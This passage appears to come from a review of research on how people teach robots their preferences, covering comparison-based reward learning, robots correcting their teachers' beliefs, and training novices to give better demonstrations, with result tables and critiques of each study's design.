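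Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, applied the idea to reward weights. Their teachers compare two arrangements of a table instead of giving demonstrations. If a comparison rules out a share V of the robot's belief, it provides

−log₂(1 − V) bits of information.

Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely. A robot that chooses its own question doesn't know the answer in advance, so its best option on average is to split them four and four, which gives it 1 bit. A person who knows the answer may be able to choose a comparison that leaves only two, which gives 2 bits. But if someone else has already taught the robot that four of the eight are wrong, a person who doesn't know this may choose the same comparison, which might now rule out only two more and give just 1 bit.

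The robot can prevent this by showing the teacher a comparison it has already learned, such as a cup on the right of the plate being better than one on the left. It picks the comparison that should correct the teacher's picture the most. In simulations, four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, and the number of rounds the robot needed grew in proportion to the number of features:

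| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 10 features | Rounds for 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 16 | 48 |
| Teachers with no information about the robot | 1.1 | 11 | 33 |
| Teachers whom the robot corrects | 0.95 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Teachers who always know the robot's belief | 0.8 | 8 | 24 |

Here teaching saves more rounds as features are added, but in the grid experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, its advantage shrank on two of the three measures when there were ten features. However, the grid teacher had to fit everything into a demonstration of fixed length, while these teachers could continue until the robot had learned enough.

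Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, with nine reward features. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final estimate was closer to the true weights when it corrected people's understanding of it than when it told them nothing (p = .006), and people's own lessons also removed more of its regret (p = .038). The effects were small. The final estimate improved by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, so if the differences follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of people did better with the corrections. The corrections didn't reduce regret significantly more than a simpler summary of the robot's belief.

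### When the robot only seems to learn

A robot's behaviour can change how people teach even when it isn't meant as feedback. Dallas and colleagues classify robots by how often they learn from teaching: never, once after the session, several times during it, or at every step. They then compare the robot's actual learning with what the teacher can see, since a robot may seem to learn when it doesn't, or learn without showing it.

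In the reviewed studies, people tended to give repetitive or overly cautious demonstrations to robots that learned only after the session. One robot that asked for demonstrations in particular situations received fewer redundant ones and reduced people's mental workload. In another study, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it didn't learn until the end. People who taught this robot cared more about variety than those whose robot stayed still, and it learned better from their demonstrations.

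These findings support the idea that people adapt to what a robot appears to know. They don't establish that people teach better when the robot learns more often, because the studies also differed in their tasks, algorithms and kinds of feedback. The review also includes only papers from the reference list of one earlier article, and no new experiment. It does point to a risk that people may spend effort adapting to what looks like progress but isn't.

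### Training people before they teach

Feedback helps people with the lesson they are giving. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun and colleagues tested whether people could also learn to teach better without help afterwards. Ten of their 20 novices practised with a headset that showed them a corridor to follow, the right angle for gripping an object, and how fast to move. The other ten gave the same number of practice demonstrations without these cues. Both groups then taught new robots without guidance. A separate group of ten novices kept receiving general warnings about speed, collisions and the robot's reach while they taught.

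| Task | Robot success, trained teachers | Practice only | Warnings during teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the practice block | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Lift a different block | 91% | 25% | 27% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% | not tested |
| Pick up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% | not tested |

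Training raised the robot's success by an average of 63 percentage points on the two blocks and 55 points on the longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, trained people still had a 24-point advantage on the obstacle task and a 39-point advantage on the fruit task. Practice alone barely helped, so people needed to find out what was wrong with their demonstrations. The warnings didn't help much either, but they differed from the training cues in content as well as timing, so we can't conclude from this comparison that training beforehand is better than feedback during the lesson.

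These robots learned policies, not reward parameters, so the results bear on reward inference only indirectly. The training may even be unsuitable for IRL, because it taught people to keep their path, grip and timing consistent, whereas Cakmak and Lopes advised teachers to look for revealing decisions. Thirty nearly identical demonstrations might teach an IRL robot little more than one would. A robot that treats consistency as evidence of what people care about, as Merker and colleagues' does, could also wrongly infer that people value a speed they were trained to use.

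Earlier studies of training also found large gains. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reported, from a study with 32 novices, that guidance and training reduced the error in a robot's learned skill by up to 66.5 per cent. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, found average improvements of 79 per cent on the skills that people had trained to teach and 64 per cent on new ones.

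*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) comes closer to reward learning, because people taught by giving numerical rewards. Twenty novices used a slider to score eight movements of a robot arm. During training, half of them saw the ideal score beside their own. Their training improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on the skill they had practised (reaching a point) and by 70 per cent on one they hadn't (reaching a line).

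However, the ideal scores came from the researchers' own reward function, which penalised large movements so heavily that one movement straight to the target received the lowest score. People were therefore learning to apply the researchers' reward function rather than express their own. In CIRL, only the person knows θ, so a trainer couldn't show them ideal scores for their own goals. Training would have to use practice tasks with known rewards and rely on the skill carrying over to those goals. The gains on unfamiliar tasks make this plausible, but none of these studies tested it with a robot that infers rewards.

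### Choosing what to tell the teacher

None of these experiments uses the same task to compare giving people general advice, showing them the robot's errors and telling them about a specific gap in its knowledge. The best evidence that help improves the demonstrations themselves comes from Cakmak and Lopes's advice, which tripled the number of people who taught optimally. This advice takes almost no effort to give and works before the robot has learned anything, but people still have to find the informative situations themselves.

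A rollout shows people the robot's errors, but they have to work out the cause themselves. In Merker and colleagues' study they often got this wrong, and the robot learned no more than it did from unguided requests. Naming the feature tells people the cause, but not which way the robot is wrong. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the name with a picture of the intended behaviour. The combination could also help when the robot lacks a feature altogether. The robot can't name a feature it can't represent, but a person watching it move might still notice the mistake.

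Naming might be especially useful with many features, because the teacher could concentrate on one or two at a time. But the robot would also have to consider more possible sets of neglected features: 2⁴ = 16 with four features, and 1,024 with ten. When Merker and colleagues doubled the number of features in simulation to eight, they first had a language model remove those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This could put a person with an unusual preference at a disadvantage, because the robot would never ask about a feature that the language model had removed.
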